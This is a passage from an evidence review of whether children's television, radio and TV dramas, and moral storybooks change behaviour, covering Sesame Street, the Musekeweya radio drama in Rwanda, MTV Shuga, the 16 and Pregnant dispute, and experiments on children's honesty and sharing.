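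How we interpret even the best-known experiments depends on how we define prosocial behaviour. In the 1973 experiment, the children who watched *Mister Rogers* became more obedient and more persistent. Obedience is prosocial if the definition includes respect for authority, but persistence at a task needn't benefit anyone else. If prosocial behaviour means caring for other people, the clearest evidence in that experiment is that the poorer children became more cooperative.

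## What did Sesame Street change, and for how long?

*Sesame Street* taught children letters, numbers and other things they needed for school, and children who could receive its broadcasts were less likely to fall behind in school. It may also have changed their attitudes to other people, but the evidence for that is weaker, partly because the show's early evaluators hardly studied this.

### Designing a programme around learning goals

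*Sesame Street* first aired in November 1969. Joan Ganz Cooney and her colleagues at the Children's Television Workshop, now Sesame Workshop, wanted to prepare preschoolers for school, especially those from poor families. They set learning goals and brought researchers into the production. In *Effects of Sesame Street*, Mares and Pan (2013) distinguish the Workshop's formative research, which tests material while producers can still change it, from its summative research, which measures what children learn from the finished programme.

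Three-year-olds can't assess a television programme for researchers, so Edward Palmer, the Workshop's director of research, observed them while they watched. According to Click Americana's *Sesame Street’s daring TV experiment defied the odds*, he gauged their interest with a "distractor", a small screen that competed with the programme for their attention. He also looked for signs that they could follow the plot and guess what was coming. This kind of testing deals with attention, the first of Bandura's four steps, but a child who pays close attention to a scene about sharing may still not share.

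Most of Sesame Street's original goals were academic. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, note that the rest covered only music, the arts and an awareness of emotions such as fear. But *Casting roles, casting votes* (Duquennois and Zeng, 2024) reports that the makers also had social aims, including racial tolerance, and that the psychiatrist Chester Pierce helped to define them. The programme showed black and white adults living as equals, which was unusual for children's television at the time.

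The first evaluators measured little of this. Buckingham's *Measuring and debating effectiveness* describes a 1973 doctoral thesis by Loretta Long, who played Susan on the programme. She had to rely on anecdotes and viewers' letters for evidence of the programme's effect on racial tolerance.

### Watching, or being encouraged to watch

The Workshop hired the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces standardised tests, to find out what children learned. In *The First Year of Sesame Street*, Ball and Bogatz (1970) describe testing 1,124 children for the first season and retesting 943 of them. The children were three to five years old and lived in five places, from Boston to northeastern California. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to watch and planned to compare them with the rest. But the programme was so popular that many of the other children watched it too, which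 ruined the comparison.

That left a comparison between children who watched a lot and children who watched a little. Time magazine reported that disadvantaged children who rarely watched gained 9%, while those who watched two or three times a week gained 15% and those who watched more than five times gained 24%. Viewing may not have caused these differences, because parents who put the programme on every day may also have practised the alphabet more with their children at home.

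For *The Second Year of Sesame Street* (1971), Bogatz and Ball chose two cities where poor families had trouble receiving the programme. They gave randomly chosen families cable television in Winston-Salem and converters for their sets in Los Angeles, and encouraged the children to watch. Kearney and Levine calculate that the encouraged children did 5.4 points better than the others on a vocabulary test, a d of 0.36. About two-thirds of that difference came from a 3.7-point fall in the other children's scores. The test adjusts scores for age, so those children had probably learned words more slowly than normal rather than forgotten any.

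This was a much better experiment, but the families received both the programme and the encouragement. A parent who hears from researchers that letters and numbers matter may start teaching them. *Sesame Street Revisited* (Cook, Appleton and colleagues, 1975) reanalysed the ETS data to separate the two effects. Buckingham reports that, without encouragement, it found gains only in recognising letters and numbers and in understanding relations such as size and position, and that even these were very small or statistically insignificant. But nobody had randomly assigned the unencouraged children to watch more or less, so differences among them may reflect their families.

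Cook and colleagues also argued that the programme was probably widening the gap between rich and poor children in the skills it taught, because better-off children watched more. Ball and Bogatz replied that closing the gap had never been a goal. Buckingham finds this implausible, since the Workshop's own documents often described closing the gap as a goal. Cooney later said that the programme had raised both groups but couldn't close the gap because "everyone was running faster".

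### Effects in 15 countries

Many countries make their own versions of *Sesame Street*, with local characters and goals. Mares and Pan pooled 24 studies of children outside the United States, with 10,596 children in 15 countries. The average d was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.39. They also calculated separate effects for three kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Examples | Studies | d (95% interval) |
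|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, numeracy and basic concepts | Letters, counting, shapes | 15 | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.40) |
| Knowledge of the world | Hygiene, road safety, nature, local culture | 13 | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) |
| Social reasoning and attitudes | Fair play, views of other ethnic groups | 17 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |

The social effect is the smallest of the three, but the differences between them are not statistically significant. In Tanzania the order was reversed for some measures. Children who saw the local version did much better at prosocial reasoning (0.86) and slightly worse on a test of early literacy (−0.13). But Mares and Pan had to leave out several studies that reported too few statistics, and those studies found little sign of better social attitudes. The true average may therefore be somewhat below 0.19.

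The social measures also have little to do with how children behave. Researchers asked children how to resolve a conflict, or whether they would like to be friends with a child who has a disability. In Kosovo, Serbian and Albanian children could give friendlier answers about each other without ever meeting.

Sesame Workshop commissioned the meta-analysis and 20 of the 24 studies in it, which is a reason for caution. However, the Workshop handed over all its reports, whatever their findings, and Mares and Pan were free to publish what they liked. Most of the studies were internal reports, so publication bias should be less of a problem than usual. We can't tell from the average how long the effects lasted, because most of the studies only tested children before and after a period of viewing.

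### Good and poor reception in 1969

Kearney and Levine studied the later effects of *Sesame Street* without knowing who had watched it. In 1969, only about two-thirds of American households could receive the show. More than half of the stations that showed it broadcast on ultra-high frequency (UHF), which doesn't carry as far as the older very-high-frequency signal, and only 54% of homes with a television had a set that could pick up UHF. Whether a child could watch therefore depended partly on the location and frequency of the nearest tower, which regulators had set years earlier.

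Kearney and Levine estimated the share of households in each county that could receive *Sesame Street*. They used commercial stations, for which a trade directory listed actual coverage, to work out how coverage depended on frequency, distance, power and tower height. They then applied the same relationship to the stations that showed the programme. This way, a county doesn't get a higher figure just because its residents were rich enough to buy new televisions.

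Comparing counties directly would still be risky, since they differ in many ways. Kearney and Levine therefore compared children who were under six when the programme began with slightly older children from the same county, who had already started school:

effect = (younger − older, with good reception) − (younger − older, with poor reception)

Anything that affects both age groups in a county equally, such as a lasting difference in wealth, drops out of this calculation.

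The study's main outcome was whether people were in the right school grade for their age in the 1980 census. Coverage was about 30 percentage points higher in a typical county with good reception than in one with poor reception, and this difference corresponded to a 3.2-point increase in the share in the right grade. About 20% of the whole sample was behind, so the increase amounts to a reduction of roughly 16% in the share who were behind. The gain was larger for boys (3.8 points) and in poorer areas. Children who had started school before 1969 showed no such difference, as one would expect if the programme was responsible.

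The size of the effect is harder to accept. In the 28 cities with audience figures, 30 points of extra coverage went with about 17 more viewers per 100 young children. If only those 17 benefited, the programme would have to have kept 3.2 of them, or nearly one in five, from falling behind. But only about one in five children was behind without it, so it would have to have helped almost every viewer who would otherwise have fallen behind. Perhaps their classmates benefited too, or the estimate is too high.

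*Sesame Street* may also not account for the whole effect. Most of the stations were public television stations that also carried *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, so children with good reception could watch both. The food stamp programme and Head Start were expanding in the same years, although Kearney and Levine adjusted for both. Because the census did not record county of birth, they had to assume that people who still lived in their home state had grown up in or near their current county. Moves within a state should make the estimated effect smaller, so its size is even harder to explain.

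Kearney and Levine found no effect on how much education people eventually completed. In the 2000 census, good television reception was associated with about one percentage point higher employment and 0.9% higher wages, but they considered the evidence inconclusive. *Early Childhood Education by Television*, the version published in 2019, calls the long-term estimates "generally imprecise".

They also used a national survey of secondary-school students to compare two year groups, only the younger of which could have seen the programme before starting school. They found no clear effect by the end of school on test scores, grades, self-esteem, work ethic or behaviour problems. One possible explanation, they say, is that the effects had faded completely. They argue that the sample was large enough to detect a difference in mathematics as small as 0.036 standard deviations between areas with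 good and poor reception. However, if only the extra viewers in areas with good reception benefited, that difference would mean an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations for each of them, so half of the effect that ETS found on vocabulary could have survived undetected.

### Teenagers and adults who had watched as children

University of Kansas researchers followed about 250 families and found that *Sesame Street* viewers learned more, even after accounting for family income, education and home environment (Education Week, 1995). Mares and Pan report that this result held for viewing at ages two and three but not for children who were four or older when the study began.

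*Early Childhood Television Viewing and Adolescent Behavior* (Anderson, Huston and Schmitt, 2001), the longest of these studies, followed up 570 teenagers whose viewing had been recorded about ten years earlier. Those who had watched more *Sesame Street* at age five had better science grades, read more for pleasure and cared more about achievement. Boys who had watched more also had better grades overall. Early viewers of *Mister Rogers* scored higher on creativity. Teenagers who had watched educational programmes as preschoolers were also less aggressive, though this was more consistent among boys than girls.

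Less aggression ten years later would be strong evidence of a lasting disposition, but the study is correlational, and the difference may be due to the parents who chose the programmes. Kearney and Levine relied on differences in broadcast reception and found no comparable benefit for grades.

Duquennois and Zeng applied the reception method to adults' attitudes, using surveys of 57,221 Americans from elections between 2006 and 2020. By then, the people who had been children in 1969 were in their late thirties to early sixties. Where coverage had been 20 percentage points higher, those young enough to have watched before starting school were 2.8 points more likely to vote. They were also 5.4 points more likely to say they had voted for a minority candidate over a white one, and 3.8 points more likely to say they had voted for a woman over a man, when their ballot offered that choice.

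These effects are very large for a programme people watched before they could read. Twenty points of extra coverage meant about 12 more viewers per 100 children. If the programme affected only those who watched it, nearly half of those 12 would have had to vote for a minority candidate when they otherwise wouldn't have. The effects are even harder to believe because Duquennois and Zeng assigned people the coverage of the county where they lived as adults, and in a smaller sample they checked, fewer than half still lived in their childhood county.

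They also report less racial bias among white people on an implicit association test, which measures how readily people pair black and white faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. But people chose to take this test online, and answers to direct questions about race relations barely shifted or moved in inconsistent directions. These age groups and places may well have differed in some way, but it's doubtful that *Sesame Street* accounts for the whole difference.

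### Did skills last longer than dispositions?

Nearly every child eventually learns the alphabet, so the advantage of knowing it early disappears, which need not happen to gains in tolerance. There is still reason to expect skills to last longer, because schools build on letters and numbers every day, and a child who reads early may enjoy reading and so do more of it. A lesson about kindness gets no such regular practice unless adults provide it.

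The evidence can't settle what Sesame Street changed or for how long. The first evaluators tested skills far more thoroughly than conduct, so there is no good early measure of conduct to show whether any effect faded. Kearney and Levine looked at academic and social outcomes in the same students and found no clear effect on either. Duquennois and Zeng reported the largest long-term effects of any study, on attitudes, but effects that large are hard to trust.

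The best evidence of a lasting benefit is the effect on whether children were in the right grade for their age, but that effect could have lasted even if no skill did. At that time, most children who fell behind did so in the first four grades. A child who knew some letters on the first day of school might avoid repeating a year, and would still be in the right grade at fifteen even if classmates who had started without knowing any letters had long since caught up.

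## Can radio and television dramas change how adults behave?

Radio and television dramas that promote a specific action, such as taking an HIV test, can change how adults behave. They change people's general outlook less reliably. Much of the best evidence comes from field experiments in Africa, where charities and broadcasters use dramas to promote health and reconciliation.

These dramas belong to a genre called education-entertainment, which puts lessons into a programme that people would follow for the story alone. Miguel Sabido, a Mexican television producer, developed a widely copied formula for it in the 1970s, based partly on Bandura's theory. Some characters behave well and prosper, while others behave badly and suffer for it. The characters most like the audience waver between the two, then choose and experience the results. A serial can show those results over months, whereas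 Bandura's laboratory films lasted a few minutes.

### Reconciliation radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi minority in three months. The radio station RTLM had encouraged the violence. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera meant to promote reconciliation. It follows two communities in conflict over land and government favours, one of which attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, defying leaders who want war. The script never mentions Hutus or Tutsis because censors would not have allowed it.

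The writers tried to influence listeners in two ways. Wise characters explain where violence comes from and how people recover from trauma, which the writers hoped would change listeners' personal beliefs. Ordinary characters befriend people from the other community and speak out against their leaders, which the writers hoped would change perceived norms, or what listeners think other people do and approve of.

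In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested both in a year-long experiment with 480 adults. She chose 12 communities, including two of genocide survivors and two of the Twa, a very small minority, and paired similar ones. Rwandans usually listen to the radio in groups, so she randomly assigned whole communities. One community in each pair heard *Musekeweya*, while the other heard *Urunana*, a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS.

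Once a month, research assistants visited each community with a portable stereo and played four 20-minute episodes to a group of 40 people. They provided local drinks and did not guide the conversation. Both sets of communities therefore gathered in the same way and heard a drama they enjoyed, and only the content differed. *Musekeweya* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the other communities not to listen for a year and promised them tapes of it afterwards. If some listened anyway, she would have underestimated its effect.

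At the end of the year, interviewers read out statements and each person pointed to one of four circles to show how strongly they agreed. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations of an underlying scale of agreement, which is roughly comparable to Cohen's d. Positive numbers are shifts in the intended direction.

| What listeners said | Shift | Statistically significant |
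|---|---|---|
| **Personal beliefs** | | |
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | 0.04 | No |
| Mass violence does not come suddenly | 0.00 | No |
| Bystanders share responsibility | −0.01 | No |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | −0.12 | No |
| Traumatised people are not "crazy" | 0.00 | No |
| Perpetrators can be traumatised too | 0.08 | No |
| People can recover from trauma | −0.15 | Yes |
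| **Perceived norms** | | |
| My children may marry outside our group | 0.28 | Yes |
| It is not naive to trust | 0.14 | Yes |
| There is no mistrust in my community | 0.10 | No |
| We should speak up when we disagree | 0.29 | Yes |
| I should talk about painful experiences | 0.22 | Yes |

The only significant change in beliefs went against the message of *Musekeweya*. Focus groups that had heard the programme also blamed violence on "evil people" more often (17.4% against 4.9%), an explanation it had tried to refute. Paluck suggests that listeners resisted messages about things they had lived through. One listener said of the genocide that "it fell upon us like a sudden rain", whereas the programme taught that violence builds up gradually.

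The shifts in norms are about as large as the average effects of prosocial television on children. For example, someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within the group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of listening to *Musekeweya*. Listeners also said they more often imagined the thoughts and feelings of prisoners, survivors, poor people and political leaders, although the difference was small.

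Paluck then measured behaviour without telling the participants. At a farewell party, her team gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes, and two researchers wrote down how people decided to share them. In the communities that had heard the health drama, the first speaker usually proposed handing everything to the local authority and the others agreed. In those that had heard *Musekeweya*, somebody often objected and suggested, for example, that the group look after the stereo itself.

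The six health communities produced one dissenting opinion and one comment about the group's ability to cooperate, while the six *Musekeweya* communities produced seven of each. The *Musekeweya* community had the higher combined count in all six pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. Objecting to a proposal about a stereo is very different from standing up to people who call for violence. But this is still better evidence of transfer than most experiments on children provide, because the stereo was valuable, people thought the research was over, and no character in the drama had shown them how to share a stereo.

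Paluck concludes that the programme changed norms and behaviour without changing personal beliefs, but her survey statements don't clearly separate norms from beliefs. "It is naive to trust" sounds like a personal opinion, and so does the statement that people should keep quiet when they disagree. The statement about mistrust in the community most plainly describes other people, and answers to it did not change significantly. Listeners may instead have changed their minds about how to act while keeping their own explanations of the genocide.

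The study also covered only 12 communities, so an unusual village or two could shift the results, and the statistical adjustment Paluck used for this tends to be unreliable with so few groups. She took all her measurements at the end of the year, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

The experiment also can't show how much listening together mattered. People who listen in a group see how their neighbours react, which could be what changes a norm. Both sets of communities discussed their programmes about equally, so discussion alone can't explain the difference between them, although discussion of *Musekeweya* specifically might. Paluck later varied discussion directly in eastern Congo, where some listeners heard a similar soap opera followed by a talk show that encouraged them to discuss it. They discussed it more but became less tolerant than those who heard the soap opera alone.

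### HIV tests in Nigeria and violence in Uganda

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young people, relationships and HIV. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco tested it in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (2019). They showed a season of it to some young adults in urban Nigeria and a series with no educational purpose to others. Eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV and were twice as likely to get tested for it. Women who had watched it were 55% less likely to test positive for chlamydia.

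The infection result is valuable because viewers can't affect it by telling researchers what they want to hear. But it appeared only among women, so it needs replication more than the HIV testing result does.

Banerjee and colleagues also told some viewers what other young people thought about the issues in the drama. If dramas work mainly by changing perceived norms, this should have strengthened the effect, but it made no significant difference. They concluded that *Shuga* worked mostly by giving people information. This seems to conflict with the results from Rwanda, but Rwandans who had lived through the genocide didn't need a drama to learn about violence, whereas many young Nigerians could still learn something about HIV.

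Almost half of married women in East Africa experience physical abuse, and witnesses normally don't report it. Green, Wilke and Cooper argue in *Silence Begets Violence* (2018) that people who report violence risk being accused of making it up. They tested short films that encouraged people to speak out. More than 10,000 people attended the screenings, in 112 Ugandan villages. Some villages, chosen at random, saw three films about violence against women, while others saw films on different topics.

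Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020), in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*, report that people's attitudes to violence against women had not changed when interviewers returned eight months later. But people, especially women, were much more willing to report it to the authorities, and fewer women had experienced it. J-PAL's *A Mass Media Intervention to Reduce Violence Against Women in Rural Uganda* gives a sample of 5,534 women and men.

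The decline in violence was measured from what women told interviewers, and some may have underreported violence because they knew the films' purpose. But the films encouraged women to disclose violence, which should have raised the reported rate, so the decline is hard to attribute to changes in reporting.

In a follow-up, Cooper, Green and Wilke (2020), in *Reducing Violence against Women in Uganda through Video Dramas*, found signs that the films had made allegations of violence more credible. Women who expect their neighbours to believe them have more reason to report violence, which gives men who know this more reason to restrain themselves. The films could therefore have reduced violence without improving violent men's character.

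### Radios with and without a campaign in Burkina Faso

Most studies of media compare one programme with another, so they can't show what people learn from ordinary broadcasting. *Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) measured the effect of ordinary broadcasting in Burkina Faso separately from the effect of a family planning campaign. Half of 16 local radio stations, chosen at random, broadcast the campaign for two and a half years. The researchers also gave radios to 1,600 women who had no access to mass media, half of them in areas without the campaign. This was an information campaign rather than a single serial drama, but it addressed the kind of decision that many dramas address.

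*The Media or the Message*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the campaign increased use of modern contraception by about 6 percentage points. The campaign changed what women believed about contraception, such as whether it was safe, but not how many children they wanted. The main results describe use around the end of the campaign, so they provide little evidence of what would happen after it stopped.

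Radios had the opposite effect in areas without the campaign. Women who received a radio there were 5.2 percentage points (14%) less likely to use contraception and held more traditional views about men and women. The estimated decline in contraceptive use is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.039 implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no decline to about 10 points. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that ordinary media are neutral. A campaign on a station that otherwise reinforces traditional views may have to undo some of that influence before it achieves anything.

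### Small families in Brazilian soap operas

Ordinary television seems to have had the reverse effect on fertility in Brazil. The network Globo produced nearly all of the country's telenovelas, evening soap operas with huge audiences. In a sample of telenovelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters under 50 had no children and another 21% had only one, while real Brazilian families were much larger.

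Globo reached different parts of the country in different years, which created a natural experiment. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare women's fertility before and after the signal arrived. Fertility was significantly lower in areas that Globo covered. The effect was largest among poorer women and those in the middle and late childbearing years, so women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later.

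La Ferrara and colleagues (2012) checked whether Globo had expanded first into places where families were already shrinking, and concluded that this didn't explain the result. It is harder to tell whether the stories mattered, because television also brings advertisements and news, and gives couples something else to do in the evening. Parents' choice of names provides some evidence that the stories did matter. In areas with Globo, the 20 most popular baby names had about a 33% chance of including the name of a main character from that year's telenovelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere.

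The telenovela study is good evidence that people imitate the lives they see on screen, even when nobody is trying to teach them anything. But it doesn't show whether dramas make people kinder, because having fewer children is a private decision, and the telenovelas linked small families to prosperity and glamour, which good deeds often don't bring.

### Did *16 and Pregnant* reduce teenage births?

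In June 2009, the American channel MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series in which each episode followed a teenager through the difficulties of pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3%. That would account for 24% of their total decline over the following year and a half, a very large effect for a television programme.

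Kearney and Levine, who also wrote the study of *Sesame Street* reception, used MTV's ratings from the year before the programme began to predict how many teenagers in each of 205 television markets would watch it. They didn't compare markets by the programme's actual popularity, since teenagers may watch a programme about pregnancy because they are already worried about it. After the programme began, births fell faster in the markets with higher predicted audiences.

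This method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the programme, births would have changed at the same rate in markets where people watched a lot of MTV and markets where they watched little. If births were already falling faster where people watched more MTV, the programme's estimated effect would include a decline that would have happened anyway.

Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects*, argued that this is what happened. They reproduced all of the original results, then extended the data back to 1999 and ran placebo tests that treated *16 and Pregnant* as if it had started in earlier years. A sound method should find no effect in these tests, but for some of those years the original method found a reduction in births.

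Kearney and Levine (2016) accepted that trends had diverged in the mid-2000s but replied that this didn't matter, because their data covered only 2005 to 2010 and showed a sharp break when the programme began. They also ran a placebo test within that period, pretending that the programme had started in early 2008. The test found a statistically insignificant decline, about a third as large as the one they had estimated for the actual start date. But the margin of error was so wide that the test couldn't rule out a false effect as large as the original estimate.

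The two sides also disagreed about how to adjust for the trends. When Jaeger and colleagues let each market follow its own curved trend, the estimated effect shrank by a third in the original period but remained statistically significant. With data from 2001 to 2012, it shrank by about 80% and was no longer significant, although it remained so over two other periods. Kearney and Levine thought testing so many versions would eventually make almost any result look fragile, and called the choice of adjustment a judgement on which reasonable researchers can disagree.

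Jaeger and colleagues made a stronger case in a heavily revised version published in 2020. They showed that the effect disappears when markets with different ethnic compositions or unemployment rates are allowed to have different trends. This objection is more convincing than the one about curved trends because it includes a possible cause of the decline. The programme began during a deep recession, which hit some places and groups much harder than others. Some viewers wrote on Twitter that the programme made them want to use birth control, so it may have prevented some pregnancies. But the birth data aren't good evidence that it prevented many.

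### What the successful programmes have in common

Long exposure probably helps, but it isn't always necessary. The Rwandans listened for a year and the campaign in Burkina Faso lasted two and a half years, yet three short films seem to have been enough in Uganda. The exposure needed may depend on how much a programme has to change. The Ugandan films only had to convince people that their neighbours would believe them, whereas *Musekeweya* was meant to repair relations between whole communities.

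The successful programmes mostly promoted specific actions that people could take. *Shuga* viewers could take an HIV test, and women in Burkina Faso could get contraception from a health centre. Neither drama nor information would have achieved much without access to tests or contraceptives. A researcher who compares campaigns without checking what services were nearby may conclude that a campaign failed to persuade people when the problem was a shortage of clinics.

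Watching or listening with others also matters, though adding more social influence doesn't always help. In Rwanda and Uganda, people watched or listened together to programmes about how neighbours treat each other, and each person had reason to care what the others thought. In Nigeria, telling people about others' opinions did not add to the drama's effect, and in Congo, encouraging discussion backfired.

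These experiments are weaker evidence about generosity than their success suggests. Someone who takes an HIV test or uses contraception is mainly looking after her own interests, so a drama only has to tell her something useful or remove a fear. Giving something up for a stranger is harder to encourage, and none of these experiments tested it. The Ugandan films came closest, because a witness who reports a violent neighbour takes a risk for somebody else. But willingness to report rose most among women, many of whom may have been thinking of their own safety.

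## Do stories about exemplary people make readers behave better?

Some stories about honest or generous people make young children behave slightly better for a few minutes, although experiments have produced conflicting results about which stories work. In studies of adults, researchers have measured feelings and test scores more often than behaviour. An adult might cry over a story about a generous woman, resolve to give more and get better at recognising other people's emotions, but still not give any money.

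### Three classic tales about lying

In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a shepherd boy lies about wolves so often that nobody believes him when one comes to eat him. Pinocchio's nose grows whenever he tells a lie. In the legend of George Washington and the cherry tree, George admits that he cut down his father's tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth.

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested these tales on 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child played a game of guessing toys from their sounds. The experimenter put out a toy that played music unrelated to what it was, told the child not to peek and left the room for a minute. A hidden camera recorded 198 of the children peeking. The experimenter then came back, covered the toy and read the child either one of the three tales or "The Tortoise and the Hare",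 which is not about lying. She then asked whether the child had peeked.

Lee and colleagues expected all three tales to increase honesty, but only the George Washington story made the peekers significantly more likely to confess. About half of the peekers who heard it confessed, compared with about 30% of those who heard about the tortoise. Lee and colleagues call this effect modest.

They suspected that the story worked because it praises honesty, whereas the other two show liars suffering. To test this, they read 60 more children a version in which George lies and his father finds out, takes away his axe and says how disappointed he is. This version had no significant effect.

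That result fits their explanation, but the new ending removed both George's confession and his father's praise. Pinocchio and the shepherd boy don't confess either. The original may therefore have worked because it shows a child how to own up, rather than because George is praised for it. A story in which George confesses and is punished anyway would distinguish between the two explanations.

The experimenter also gave the groups different instructions. Before asking about the peeking, she told children who had heard the original story to be like George, and told the others not to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* (Ding, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such instructions matter, with 383 children aged three to six. Stories that praised honesty made children more honest only when the experimenter encouraged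 them to be like the hero. Young children often can't see how a story applies to their own situation until someone tells them.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The clearest support comes from a study in China, *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which replaced Washington with figures from Chinese tales and tested 108 five- and six-year-olds, all of whom peeked. After a story about a boy whose uncle praised him for admitting that he had picked flowers, 36% confessed, compared with 14% after a story about a boy whose father punished him for lying and 8% after an unrelated story. The difference between the praise and punishment stories was statistically significant. This is better evidence than Lee and colleagues had, because they compared each tale only with the control story. But each group had only 36 children, so the 36% who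 confessed after the praise story were 13 children.

Nobody told these children to imitate the hero, so the result conflicts with what Ding and colleagues found. Sai and colleagues suggest that stories about real people may work better than stories about animals or imaginary princes, and that a story from one culture may not work in another.

*The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (Liang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) also found that the Washington story made children more honest and the punishment stories didn't, this time with Chinese children aged 7 to 11. After the Washington story, 79% of the children were honest, compared with 43% in the control group. However, the researchers counted children who had never peeked as honest, even though the story came after the chance to peek. If fewer children in the Washington group happened to peek, that group would look more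 honest even if the story had no effect.

Other attempts failed or gave different results. Sai and colleagues describe a Romanian experiment in which neither praise nor punishment stories increased confessions. NUS's *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children's honesty?* (2025) found that in Singapore the Washington story made three- and four-year-olds more honest but had no effect on five- and six-year-olds. Aydin's *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?* (2024) found the reverse pattern in Turkey, where only *Pinocchio* significantly reduced lying among 176 children aged four and five. Aydin told the stories before the guessing game rather than after it, so *Pinocchio* may have discouraged some children from peeking, which would have left them with nothing to lie about.

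The Romanian researchers also asked children what a child who had spilled water on the carpet would do. Most (86%) said the child would tell their mother. Yet about half of those who had peeked at the toy lied about it, and children's answers did not predict who lied. Three-quarters expected the mother to react badly, usually by punishing the child. The Washington story may therefore work by reassuring children that adults won't be angry, rather than by making them care more about honesty.

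A second experiment by Sai and colleagues gives some evidence against that. When the experimenter said only that she would be happy if the child told the truth, 14% of the peekers confessed. When she also told the praise story, 37% did. The story seems to have an effect beyond that of simple reassurance, but it also takes longer, and the researchers did not test the reassurance with an unrelated story of the same length.

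All these experiments tested children within minutes of the story, in a situation much like the one it described. Confessing to an adult carries some risk for a child, so it tests conduct better than asking whether lying is wrong. But nobody has shown that the story makes a child more truthful the following week.

### Human heroes and animal heroes

Many children's stories teach good behaviour through animals that talk and wear clothes. In 2018, Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea tested whether this helps, in *Do Storybooks with Anthropomorphized Animal Characters Promote Prosocial Behaviors in Young Children?* They gave ten stickers each to 96 children aged four to six and let them share some with another child. Then they read each child one of three books: a story about a raccoon who learns to share, the same story with human characters, or a book about seeds. Afterwards, they gave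 each child another chance to share.

Children who read the human version shared more stickers than before, while those who read about the raccoon or about seeds shared fewer. According to the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, children who thought of the animals as having human characteristics shared more after the animal book. The researchers suggest that some of the others didn't see the animals as similar to themselves.

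A later experiment did not find the same advantage. *The Animals in Moral Tales* (2022) reports on 179 children aged three to seven who heard one of four picture books, about sharing or being busy, with human or animal characters. All four groups gave away more stickers afterwards, and the human sharing story did no better than the others. Since giving also rose after the control books about being busy, the children may simply have become more generous the second time an adult asked.

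The experiment in Singapore also compared human and animal heroes by turning George Washington into an elephant or a rat. Among the younger children, the rat was significantly less effective than the human boy. NUS notes that children dislike rats, so the problem may have been the choice of animal.

Kruse, Faller and Read (2020), in *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, found that personalised books produced no more sharing than ordinary ones, although making the hero more like the child should help if similarity matters. Children retold the stories with a sharing moral in more detail than the control story but didn't share more, which appears to be the gap between learning and performance that Bandura described.

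Storybooks seem to have some effect on conduct. Ciesielska, Kucirkova and Thomson (2025), in *How the Type and Context of Children's Storybook Reading Relate to Select Empathy Skills*, pooled 21 studies of 2,293 children aged two to ten. They found a significant effect on prosocial behaviour but none on children's understanding of other people's thoughts, emotions or points of view. This is the opposite of what one would expect if stories made children kinder by teaching them to understand others. Reading alone or with one adult predicted better overall scores, but reading in groups did not, so group listening, which may have helped radio dramas in Rwanda, may not help picture books. There were too few studies to say which kinds of story work best.

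### When an exemplar is too good

Readers may admire an exemplar but conclude that ordinary people couldn't do the same. Han, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, using stories about people who help others. Undergraduates who read about attainable exemplars became more engaged in voluntary service than those who read about unattainable ones or read stories with no moral content. In a second experiment in middle-school classes, stories about the pupils' peers worked better than stories about historical figures.

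Voluntary service takes hours, so it is a more demanding outcome than sharing stickers. But the second experiment did not randomly assign individual pupils, and some classes may already have been more interested in volunteering. Peers are also easier to emulate and more like the reader, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these matters.

Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda had found something similar with an academic rather than a moral exemplar in *Superstars and Me* (1997). They showed accounting students an article about an outstanding student who was about to graduate. First-year students, who still had time to match her, rated themselves more highly afterwards, but fourth-year students did not. By this reasoning, the young George Washington is a better exemplar for children than he might seem, because although he grows up to be president, in the story he is a child who has misbehaved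 and must decide whether to admit it, like the children in the experiments.

An exemplar can also make readers feel judged. Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez showed this in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008). In one experiment, participants played detective in a case where the evidence pointed to the only black suspect. Some then learned that another participant had refused to do the task because it was racist. People who had already done the task disliked this rebel, while people who had only watched did not. The participants resented the rebel because they believed the rebel would look down on them. The resentment disappeared when participants first wrote about a trait or value important to them, presumably because they then felt less defensive.

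Julia Minson and Monin found the same thing with meat-eaters in *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012). When asked what words came to mind about vegetarians, 47% of the meat-eaters gave at least one negative word, and those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior were more negative. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians lower if they imagined how vegetarians would judge them before giving their ratings rather than afterwards.

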